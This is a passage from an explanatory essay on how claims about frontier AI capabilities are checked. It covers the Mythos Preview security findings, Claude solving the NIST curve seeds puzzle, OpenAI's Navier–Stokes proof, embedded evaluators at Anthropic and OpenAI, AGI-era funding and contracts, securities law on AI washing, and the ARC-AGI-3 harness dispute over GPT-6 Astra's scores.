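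The most striking evidence of Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws was that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations had also started searching much harder, with Anthropic paying much of the cost, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily inspected piece of free software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools on it. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it searched better than those tools. Because curl had already been cleaned up so thoroughly, this result cannot settle whether the model searches better in software generally. Epoch thought the model's real advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged better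 which flaws mattered.

Anthropic was therefore right to claim a leap in one ability, but its claim about the other was unproven. The critics who called the claim pure hype in April were wrong, but they had good reason to ask for more evidence. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Customers could now judge most of its abilities, but Anthropic's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so the disputed abilities remained the hardest to check.

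### An answer that anyone can check

Some problems are hard to solve, but their solutions are easy to verify. For these problems, a developer can prove that it has an answer without letting anyone use the system that found it.

Much of the internet's security depends on elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to sign messages. The US government published a standard set of them in 2000. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied a number called a seed for each curve, and a fixed procedure turned the seed into part of the curve's definition. Because the agency never explained where the seeds came from, some people suspected it of trying huge numbers of seeds until it found a curve with a secret weakness. According to the usual, more innocent story, an NSA employee named Jerry Solinas made the seeds from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgot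 the exact words. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty to anyone who could find the original wording.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced on 16 October that the NIST elliptic curve seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started from the computer's clock. Faridi's *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the story about the joke, and that Claude solved it in under 30 minutes.

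Valsorda did not need to trust Claude or Anthropic. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes writing a separate program for the procedure:

1. Start the generator with the time, in seconds since 1970.
2. Take 20 bytes of its output as a possible seed.
3. Work out the curve, and reject the seed if the curve is unsuitable.
4. Repeat with the next 20 bytes.

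A start time of 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997, for example, gives the seed of the most widely used curve as the 1,842nd candidate. The chance that a given seed would match by coincidence is about 1 in 2^121. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and the published seeds all appear within about 7,000 candidates of their start times, so there are roughly 2^39 possibilities to search, out of the 2^160 values a seed can take.

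The discovery also nearly eliminates the suspicion of a back door. Valsorda calculated that even an agency free to choose any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 usable curves after it, would have had only about 2^30 options, while the attack that critics had proposed needed about 2^70. The procedure produces about twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published, which remains unexplained.

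Anyone can repeat Valsorda's check, but it only confirms the answer. The public must rely on Anthropic for the claims that Claude took less than half an hour and that nobody steered it.

A developer can even commit itself to an answer that would be dangerous to publish, by posting a short digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the contents. Once the answer is safe to release, the developer publishes it, and anyone can confirm that it matches the fingerprint. Robert Hooke similarly published his law of springs as an anagram in 1676 and gave the solution two years later.

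### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI used an unreleased system to settle a much more famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

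On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. Reporters first heard the claim on a press call, and that day's headline in Stan (2026) was *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*. The headline was out of date almost at once, because OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a written proof and a version for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. A mathematician who trusts Lean still has to confirm that the theorem it checked is the one the Clay Mathematics Institute asked about, but this takes far less work than reading the proof.

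The proof is correct and solves the problem. Clay has not formally recognised it, because its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that Clay could not award the prize before late 2028 and that OpenAI has said it will not claim the money.

How the system reached its result is still disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying that OpenAI began its attempt after hearing about their work. Buckmaster asked whether the model had been trained on their sessions and got no answer, but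 he made no accusation. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its public release. It could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, points out that nobody has evidence that the model was trained on the drafts. If it was, this would be contamination, and the result would be weaker evidence of what the system can discover by itself. Lean cannot show whether the model borrowed an idea, because it checks only that the proof is correct.

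### Nine per cent of 4,000 problems

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

Readers know the number of attempts, so they can calculate a success rate of about 9%. The rate for full solutions is somewhat lower because the 372 include partial progress. These rates apply to open problems in general only if the 4,000 are typical of them.

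According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, so people have to read the remaining 400 or so. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reported that the company had found a sign error affecting three papers. More may contain mistakes, because nobody could have read all 722 carefully in a day. Readers must also check whether each result is new, as the false claim about Erdős problems had shown a year earlier.

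A 9% success rate is remarkable for problems that mathematicians had left unsolved, but it would be useless for booking flights. Mathematicians can easily discard the failures using Lean, whereas a traveller would discover a wrong booking only at the airport. To rely on a system without such a checker, people need to know how often it fails and whether it gives any warning when it does, which a collection of correct proofs doesn't show.

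The Navier–Stokes result has the same limitation. OpenAI ran its model on all six unsolved Millennium problems and announced a solution to one. That took up to 10,000 copies of the model working at once for 88 hours and cost millions of dollars. The result showed that the system could do mathematics at the highest level, but not that a customer asking an ordinary question once would get a good answer.

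Such results also do not establish generality, however many there are. Problems whose answers can be checked easily and with certainty are concentrated in mathematics, programming and cryptography. Developers can train a model intensively on these problems because a computer can mark each attempt automatically, which is also why outsiders can verify the answers. A system may therefore be much better at them than at running a project, judging a job applicant or making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

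### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone independent needs access inside the company to learn about failures, human help or training data. Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had agreed to allow this, and OpenAI did the same in mid-November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
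| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Each organisation publishes independently |
| Company's powers | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

People with employee access could have answered many of the questions sceptics asked about Mythos Preview in April. They could find out how many attempts a result took, what the engineers did, and how the model performed on tasks the company left out of its announcement. They can also see models long before release, when a warning is most useful.

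Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners work for the government and have a legal right to see the bank's records, whereas METR sees only what Anthropic has agreed to show it, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. However, METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners' findings are normally secret.

The powers to redact and delay are reasonable in principle, since a report on a model's hacking ability could help attackers, and companies have real trade secrets. But readers cannot judge what a redaction conceals, and a single missing number might be important. Readers could trust a report more if the evaluators could at least say how much the company had removed and whether the removals changed the overall impression the report gives. A delay matters most just before a launch, because a warning published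 afterwards comes too late for the first customers.

The agreed scope of an evaluation may restrict evaluators more than any redaction does. An embedded assessor with access to OpenAI's training records could probably find out whether they included Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts, but only if OpenAI had agreed to let the assessor check.

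## 2019 to 2026: how credibility becomes funding, and what contracts and law require

Investors can demand the kind of access METR has at Anthropic, because a company that needs their money has a reason to grant it. Yet since 2024, some investors have put billions of dollars into AI companies that had shown nothing to the public and very little to their backers.

### Billions before a product

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI says its only product will be a safe form of superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human ability. Three months later, with ten employees, the company raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion, which Business Day (2024) counted among investors' "outsize bets on exceptional talent". The valuation reached $32 billion in April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI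 co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product* cites a Financial Times report that even investors had only limited insight into the research.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. In April, Fortune (2025) remarked that it was not yet clear what the company did. In July, the company confirmed that it had raised $2 billion in a seed round, a startup's first substantial funding. Hinchliffe (2025) calls it the largest seed round ever. The company had no revenue or products at the time, according to DealStreetAsia's *No revenue, no product but AI startup Thinking Machines valued at $12b*.

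| Company | Date | Money | Valuation | What outsiders could examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Nothing |
| SSI | April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Nothing |
| SSI | July 2026 | Undisclosed; $5 billion by one estimate | Undisclosed | Nothing |
| Thinking Machines | July 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion | Nothing |
| Thinking Machines | In talks, September to November 2026 | $5 billion to $6 billion | About $40 billion | A service for customising models, and a model of its own |

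Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, invested in SSI in July 2026. NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had acted after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research", and that SSI would get about ten times as much computing power. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes SSI's own summary, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." The investment is better evidence than a founder's word, because Nvidia has people who can judge such research. But Nvidia could also profit from winning over a customer that had relied mainly on Google's chips, even if the research led nowhere.

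In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) raised hopes of a launch. But by 14 November SSI had gone 29 months without releasing a model, product, paper or demonstration, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). FutureSearch put the chance of any release before the end of the year at 5%.

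Thinking Machines has shown much more. In October 2025 it launched Tinker, a service that lets customers adapt existing models to their needs. On 15 July 2026 it released its first model, Inkling, for anyone to download, and conceded that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today". Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) includes results from a leaderboard on which people compare web applications without knowing which model built them. Inkling came seventh of the 18 models listed, level with one of Anthropic's older models. A company cannot exaggerate for long about a model it has published, as Matt Shumer had found with Reflection 70B.

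Staff seem to have mattered to investors at least as much as the model did. In January 2026 two co-founders and another early researcher left Thinking Machines Lab to return to OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* said the departures might endanger a planned funding round at a $50 billion valuation. By September, with Inkling released, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* put the valuation under discussion at $40 billion or more. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, put Nvidia's share at about half the money. In November the round was still in preparation and a third of the team had left, according to Statsenko (2026) on the Russian business site rb.ru. The company had more to show than in January but a lower valuation, though investors'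 general mood may explain part of the fall.

### What investors accept instead

Gompers, Gornall, Kaplan and Strebulaev (2020) surveyed 885 venture capitalists, and 47% named the management team as the most important factor in deciding whether to invest. Sutskever's record includes helping to create AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, and working on OpenAI's GPT models. Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion* attributes investors' interest to his reputation and to the novel approach he said he was taking. His record is good evidence that he can recognise a promising idea, but weaker evidence about this one, which he described to Reuters only as "a new mountain to climb".

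The scarcity of staff also limits investors' potential losses, because a larger company may buy a failing laboratory for its people. Google valued DeepMind at about $8 million per employee in 2014. SSI has roughly 50 employees, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), so its $32 billion valuation comes to about $640 million per employee. A buyer is unlikely to pay that much for staff alone, so most of the valuation must reflect hopes for the research. Staff can also leave without the investors' consent. Gross left SSI for Meta in 2025.

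A third substitute is the scaling trend. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell in a regular way as they used more computing power to train it:

loss ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. A laboratory can use such a curve to forecast a larger model's loss before paying to train it, which neither Dostert nor Rosenblatt could do for their machines. But the curve does not show which abilities will come with a lower loss. SSI's investors also could not rely on it, because Sutskever had argued in late 2024 that training data was running out and that the field had to find something new to scale.

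Revenue is the hardest of these to dispute. OpenAI took in nearly $4 billion in 2024, Reuters reports, so many customers had judged its models worth paying for. But revenue measures only how useful a product is at a given price. A company could earn billions from a program that only writes code, and could raise sales by charging less than the service costs to run.

### The arithmetic of a long shot

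Suppose an investor buys SSI shares at the $32 billion valuation. If the company succeeds, it will be worth $2 trillion, but by then it will have issued so many new shares that the investor's portion has halved. Success returns 0.5 × 2,000 / 32, or about 31 times the stake. If the company fails, a sale of its staff and equipment returns 30% of the stake. With a probability p of success,

expected return = 31p + 0.3(1 − p).

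An investor who thinks SSI has a 5% chance of succeeding should expect to get back about 1.8 times the stake, and one who thinks it has a 1% chance should expect only about 0.6 times. The investor breaks even at 2.3%. These figures are invented, but with reasonable ones, too, an investor can be right to fund a project that will probably fail. J. Andrew Rogers warned AGI founders in 2007 that venture funds could not take such odds with other people's money, but a large fund can if each bet is a small part of its portfolio.

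Nothing SSI has published helps anyone tell a 5% chance of success from a 1% chance. The estimated payoff is easier to change. If the founders persuade the investor that success would be worth $20 trillion, the break-even chance drops to about 0.2%, even though nobody has learned anything about the research. Founders therefore have an incentive to promise more under this calculation. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky rejected the same reasoning as an argument for donating to the Singularity Institute.

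Careful investors can assign a lower probability, p, to larger promises, and they can insist on paying less. Neither works well when other investors are eager to buy. A person who bought SSI shares in September 2024 had a paper gain of about six times by the following April, although there was no public evidence that the research had advanced. An investor who expects this to happen again only needs to predict what the next investor will believe.

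Few studies measure the effect of such beliefs well. Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2017) ran one of the best experiments on early investors. They sent about 17,000 emails describing 21 startups to 4,500 investors and randomly varied which facts each investor saw. Investors were more likely to click for further details when the email described a strong founding team. Information about sales, user growth or existing investors had no significant effect on average. Clicking shows much less commitment than investing, but the random assignment means that the information about founders caused the difference in clicks.

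Evidence about the AI label itself is weaker. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 European companies classified as AI startups. It found no evidence in about 40% of them that AI was important to the product, and reported that companies with the label attracted between 15% and 50% more money per funding round than other software companies. The label may not have caused the difference, since real AI companies may need more money or have better prospects. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) provides a cleaner comparison from the internet bubble, using listed companies that changed their names to include ".com" or similar. The companies' shares rose by about 74% more than expected in the ten days around the announcement, and those with little internet business gained about as much as the rest. This is strong evidence that a word in a company's name could raise its share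 price in 1999, and a reason to suspect that a label can affect prices now.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a contract that made ownership of technology depend on the meaning of AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in 2019, Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. A charity then controlled OpenAI, and the clause was meant to prevent an investor from owning the most powerful system OpenAI ever built.

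The charter's definition is too vague for a contract worth billions. It does not specify which jobs count, how many make "most", or whether the system must be cheaper than the people it outperforms. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had added a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

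A profit figure is easier to argue about in court, but it doesn't measure the range of a system's abilities. A narrow system could pass by selling enough advertising, and a system with the full range of human ability could fail if competitors drove prices too low for it to make a profit. Even the financial test required judgement, because it depended on what the systems *could* earn.

A declaration of AGI could have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft, so OpenAI gained from a low standard for AGI and Microsoft from a high one. OpenAI paid Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly 20%, which would be about $2.3 billion on the $11.6 billion that OpenAI expected to take in during 2025. Given these interests, outsiders could no longer treat either company's opinion about AGI as a purely scientific judgement.

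The two companies changed the terms in October 2025, when OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation and Microsoft received about 27% of it. They changed the terms again in April 2026.

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board, with a reported profit test from 2023 | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel must verify it | The announcement mentions no such decision |
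| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Excludes AGI | Runs to 2032 and includes models built after AGI | Runs to 2032, but Microsoft is no longer the only licensee |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Tied to the period before AGI | Continue until the panel verifies AGI | Continue to 2030 whatever the technology does, up to a total cap |

The panel was a sensible idea, since neither company would judge its own case. But it would still have needed a definition of AGI, and the companies did not publish one or name the panel's members. The April terms avoid this problem by using dates. In September 2026, OpenAI proclaimed an "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra, in the words of International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026), but the announcement did not change what it owed Microsoft under those terms.

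Several executives had meanwhile become less keen on the term AGI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that a company claiming an AGI milestone for itself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that the real benchmark would be economic growth of 10%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that August that AGI was "not a super useful term", because people defined it in so many ways. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had preferred "powerful AI" since 2024 because he considered AGI imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction.

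They were right that the term is imprecise, and Thais and many others with no money at stake had made the same complaint. But Nadella spoke when his company stood to lose from a declaration of AGI. Vaguer terms are also convenient for forecasters, because no one can show that a forecast of "increasingly capable systems" missed its date.

### Facts, forecasts and praise in securities law

American securities law forbids a company to lie about its technology but does not require it to demonstrate the technology before selling shares. Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, prohibits false or misleading statements about matters important to investors. It applies to private startups as well as listed companies. A speaker's legal risk depends on the kind of statement.

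"Our software completes 95% of purchases without human help" is a statement of present fact, so anyone with the records can check whether it was true when the company made it. An investor who sues under the rule must also show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

Lawyers call a statement like "Our software is revolutionary" puffery. Courts usually dismiss legal claims based on such statements because they think no reasonable investor would rely on something so vague.

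An honest opinion that turns out to be wrong is not fraud, but it can still mislead investors, as the Supreme Court explained in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about the documents a company files when it offers shares. A company that writes "we believe our system is safe" implies that it has a reasonable basis for the belief. If its own engineers have told it the opposite and it leaves that out, investors may have a case. "We have built AGI" probably counts as an opinion when the company doesn't define AGI. If the company defines it by a measurable standard, the sentence becomes much more like a statement of fact, so a cautious company has a legal reason to leave the term undefined.

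Forecasts have special protection under a 1995 statute, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. Its "safe harbour" blocks a private lawsuit over a forward-looking statement in either of two main situations:

- The company labelled the statement as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings about what could make the result different.
- The investor cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

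Nvidia's press release about SSI ends with a standard paragraph that labels the company's expectations as forward-looking, cites the two sections of law that create the safe harbour, and lists risks from manufacturing defects to changes in customers' preferences. The paragraph protects Nvidia's predictions, but not false statements about the present. SSI could not use the safe harbour for its own forecasts, because the statute covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC. In the same release, Sutskever says that SSI has "research that is worthy of scaling up". This is a statement about the present, but a court would probably treat it as opinion or praise because it is so vague.

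The safe harbour also does not bind the SEC, which can bring cases that private investors cannot, and it excludes initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the general public. Courts can still excuse a forecast in an offering if it came with specific warnings, under an older judge-made doctrine. But buyers can sue the company over an important false statement in its registration document without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Founders therefore tend to be more guarded about the future in a prospectus than on a podcast.

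### Three cases of AI washing

Regulators use the term "AI washing" for misleading investors or customers about how much AI a product uses or what that AI can do. The SEC announced its first two AI washing cases, both against investment advisers, on 18 March 2024.

Delphia, a Toronto company, told clients that it used their spending and social media data to help its AI "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC found that it had no such capability. Delphia had admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had never used clients' data in this way, but kept making the claim. Global Predictions of San Francisco called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts", and the SEC found both claims false. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000 to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

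On 9 April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York and the SEC accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million. Saniger had told them that Nate's AI could complete a purchase on any shopping website without human help, except in rare cases. According to the indictment, the true automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre typed in the orders. Prosecutors allege that Saniger hid the rate from most employees by calling it a trade secret. The company ran out of money and sold its assets in January 2023, and investors lost nearly everything. Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, which prosecutors have to prove and which each carry a maximum sentence of 20 years.

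If they are accurate, an investor could have exposed the company by placing a few hundred orders at random times, including the middle of the night in Manila, and measuring how long each took. Investors could also have asked for the payroll.

All three cases concern claims about the present. Somebody could check whether Delphia used the data and whether software or a person filled in Nate's forms, without a court having to decide what intelligence is or whether a forecast was reasonable. The law therefore restricts modest, checkable claims the most. A founder risks prison for falsely saying that a program handles checkouts today, but very little for sincerely predicting that it will do all human work within five years.

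### Before the share offerings

OpenAI's published terms advised investors in its former for-profit company to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation" and added that it might be hard to know what role money would play in a world after AGI. The warning was unusually frank and reasonable as legal caution, but it also made the company sound enormously important, which could attract some investors.

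In October 2025 Reuters reported that OpenAI was preparing for an initial public offering that could value it at up to $1 trillion. Anthropic was preparing its own in 2026. The SEC allows a company to submit a draft of its registration document confidentially and publish it as late as 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Until it does, the public has to judge the company by interviews and blog posts, which are held to a lower standard of care than the registration document.

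A prospectus would have to be more specific. A company that expects its models to be doing most of its research within two years would need to explain why it expects this and what could prevent it. If it also believes that such models could cause a catastrophe, it would have to list that as a risk. Both statements depend on the same forecast of capability, so investors could check whether the company was more confident in that forecast when describing profits than when describing dangers.

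On 18 November 2026, before Anthropic's IPO, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that called it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports the main accusation, that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause development unilaterally if it could not make its models safe enough. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

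The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Their agreement is some evidence that the complaint is more than factional, although they may have signed for opposite reasons, for example because they think Anthropic is reckless or because they think its warnings are insincere. The signatures are not evidence of how Anthropic's models behave, and METR's reports are a better source on that.

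The dropped commitment is the strongest part of the case because anyone can compare the old policy with the new one. Anthropic defended the change at the time. Jared Kaplan, by then its chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors kept going, and the company promised regular public reports on the risks of its models instead. This is a serious argument about strategy, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it gained trust by making the commitment. People who relied on that promise have reason to give the next one less weight.

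Anthropic's reputation for caution helps it recruit researchers and win customers in banking and medicine. If the critics in this dispute are right, that reputation, which is part of what shareholders would be buying, is less secure than it looks. If they are wrong and Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model, shareholders would bear much of the cost of that decision. Anthropic will have to state in its prospectus which safety commitments still bind it and which it can change by itself.

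## September to December 2026: the claim that AGI has arrived

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a small group of organisations and said that paying customers would get it within days. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026), when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term AGI no longer had anything to do with OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept.

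Brockman had been even vaguer before the launch. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". His prediction is about what people will call AGI, so testing it would require a survey rather than a benchmark.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. It was his second such declaration of the year, and he had based the first on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with 400,000 more on the way. Huang was therefore also praising his own product. Investors took little notice, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg,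 2026).

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Their statements were therefore assertions. But Astra existed and outsiders had already tested it, unlike most systems people have made such claims about.

### Games without instructions

Brockman and many reporters cited ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's newest benchmark. It consists of small turn-based games on a coloured grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to try actions, watch what changes, work out what counts as winning and then plan how to achieve it.

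ARC Prize scores a player by how many actions it needs as well as by whether it finishes. To set the standard, it had about 500 members of the public play the games before the launch, without choosing them for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the scoring rule was roughly

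score for a level = (baseline actions / player's actions)², up to a maximum of 100%.

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for that level. A model with a total score of 60% may have finished more than 60% of the games but taken more actions than the baseline.

The baseline is stricter than "an average person" because it leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average human tester would score 48%. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games is also true, but only in the sense that at least one person could solve each game.

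At the launch in March, the best leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026).

### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results on hidden games, under two harnesses and at six settings for how much the model reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gain from the adapter, in points |
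|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The adapter runs cost roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 on the standard harness. All twelve runs cost more than the foundation's usual limit of $10,000.

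Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The odd fall from 35.2% with no reasoning to 17.5% with a little suggests that single runs may vary a lot. OpenAI's announcement gave the best of the six adapter scores, 99.9%, while a draft it had sent to journalists gave 98.6%, the score at maximum effort. This mild selection changes nothing important because all six scores are close to 100%.

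OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which came out five weeks before Astra, explains what the adapter does. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each move. The standard harness discarded this reasoning after each move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. When the record of a game grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's version keeps the reasoning between moves and summarises an overlong record instead of cutting off the beginning.

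These two changes raised the score of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the 25 public games. Sol had scored 7.8% on the hidden games with the standard harness.

After Astra's launch, its score of 99.9% was widely compared with Sol's 7.8%. The comparison came from the results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which printed the two numbers side by side, with a footnote saying that Astra had run on OpenAI's harness. Because both the model and the harness differ, the comparison does not show how much of the 92-point gap is due to each. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, a gap of 55 points. With the adapter, the nearest available comparison is 99.9% for Astra and 38.3% for Sol, a gap of about 62 points, though Sol's figure comes from the public games.

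Astra was far better than Sol on either comparison, so OpenAI did not need the mixed comparison. The company also knew from its July experiments that the new settings roughly tripled Sol's score. The technology site TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage repeated the 99.9% and 7.8% figures without mentioning the harness.

Comparing Astra with Sol also makes Astra's lead look larger. In the same OpenAI table, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the standard harness, the best result from any other model. Astra's 62.7% was about eight times Sol's score, but only about twice that of Claude Opus 5.

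### Which harness is fair

Supporters of the standard harness want to compare models under identical conditions. ARC Prize gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide which notes to keep. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. The Decoder also points out that the official scores avoid provider-specific settings. Outsiders can read the notes, whereas the adapter carries forward reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see.

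OpenAI replies that no benchmark measures a model alone. Its customers get both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex, any developer can switch them on, and neither is specific to puzzles. OpenAI therefore argues that a harness that discards a model's reasoning after each move measures a product that few people use. ARC Prize's testing policy partly supports this argument, because its stated aim is to put people and machines through the same procedure, and the human players could remember their earlier moves.

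Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported in October that outside researchers attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. That description does not fit ARC-AGI-3 well, because the adapter changes what the model retains and contains no hints about the games.

Other harnesses do much more. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, gave Claude Opus 5 a command line and a file containing the history of each game. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote 734 small programs across 25 games, and that its score rose from 30.16% to 99.95%. Nvidia reported 100% with the same model and its own harness. The human testers could not write programs to search for solutions, so these scores are poor evidence about how a model compares with a person. But they show that an older model could finish the benchmark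 with a capable enough harness, so Astra's 99.9% seems weaker evidence that a threshold has been crossed.

The result with the adapter is a better estimate of what an Astra customer can expect, while the result with the standard harness is better for comparing companies. ARC Prize decided to publish both results from then on, with labels.

### What ARC Prize concluded

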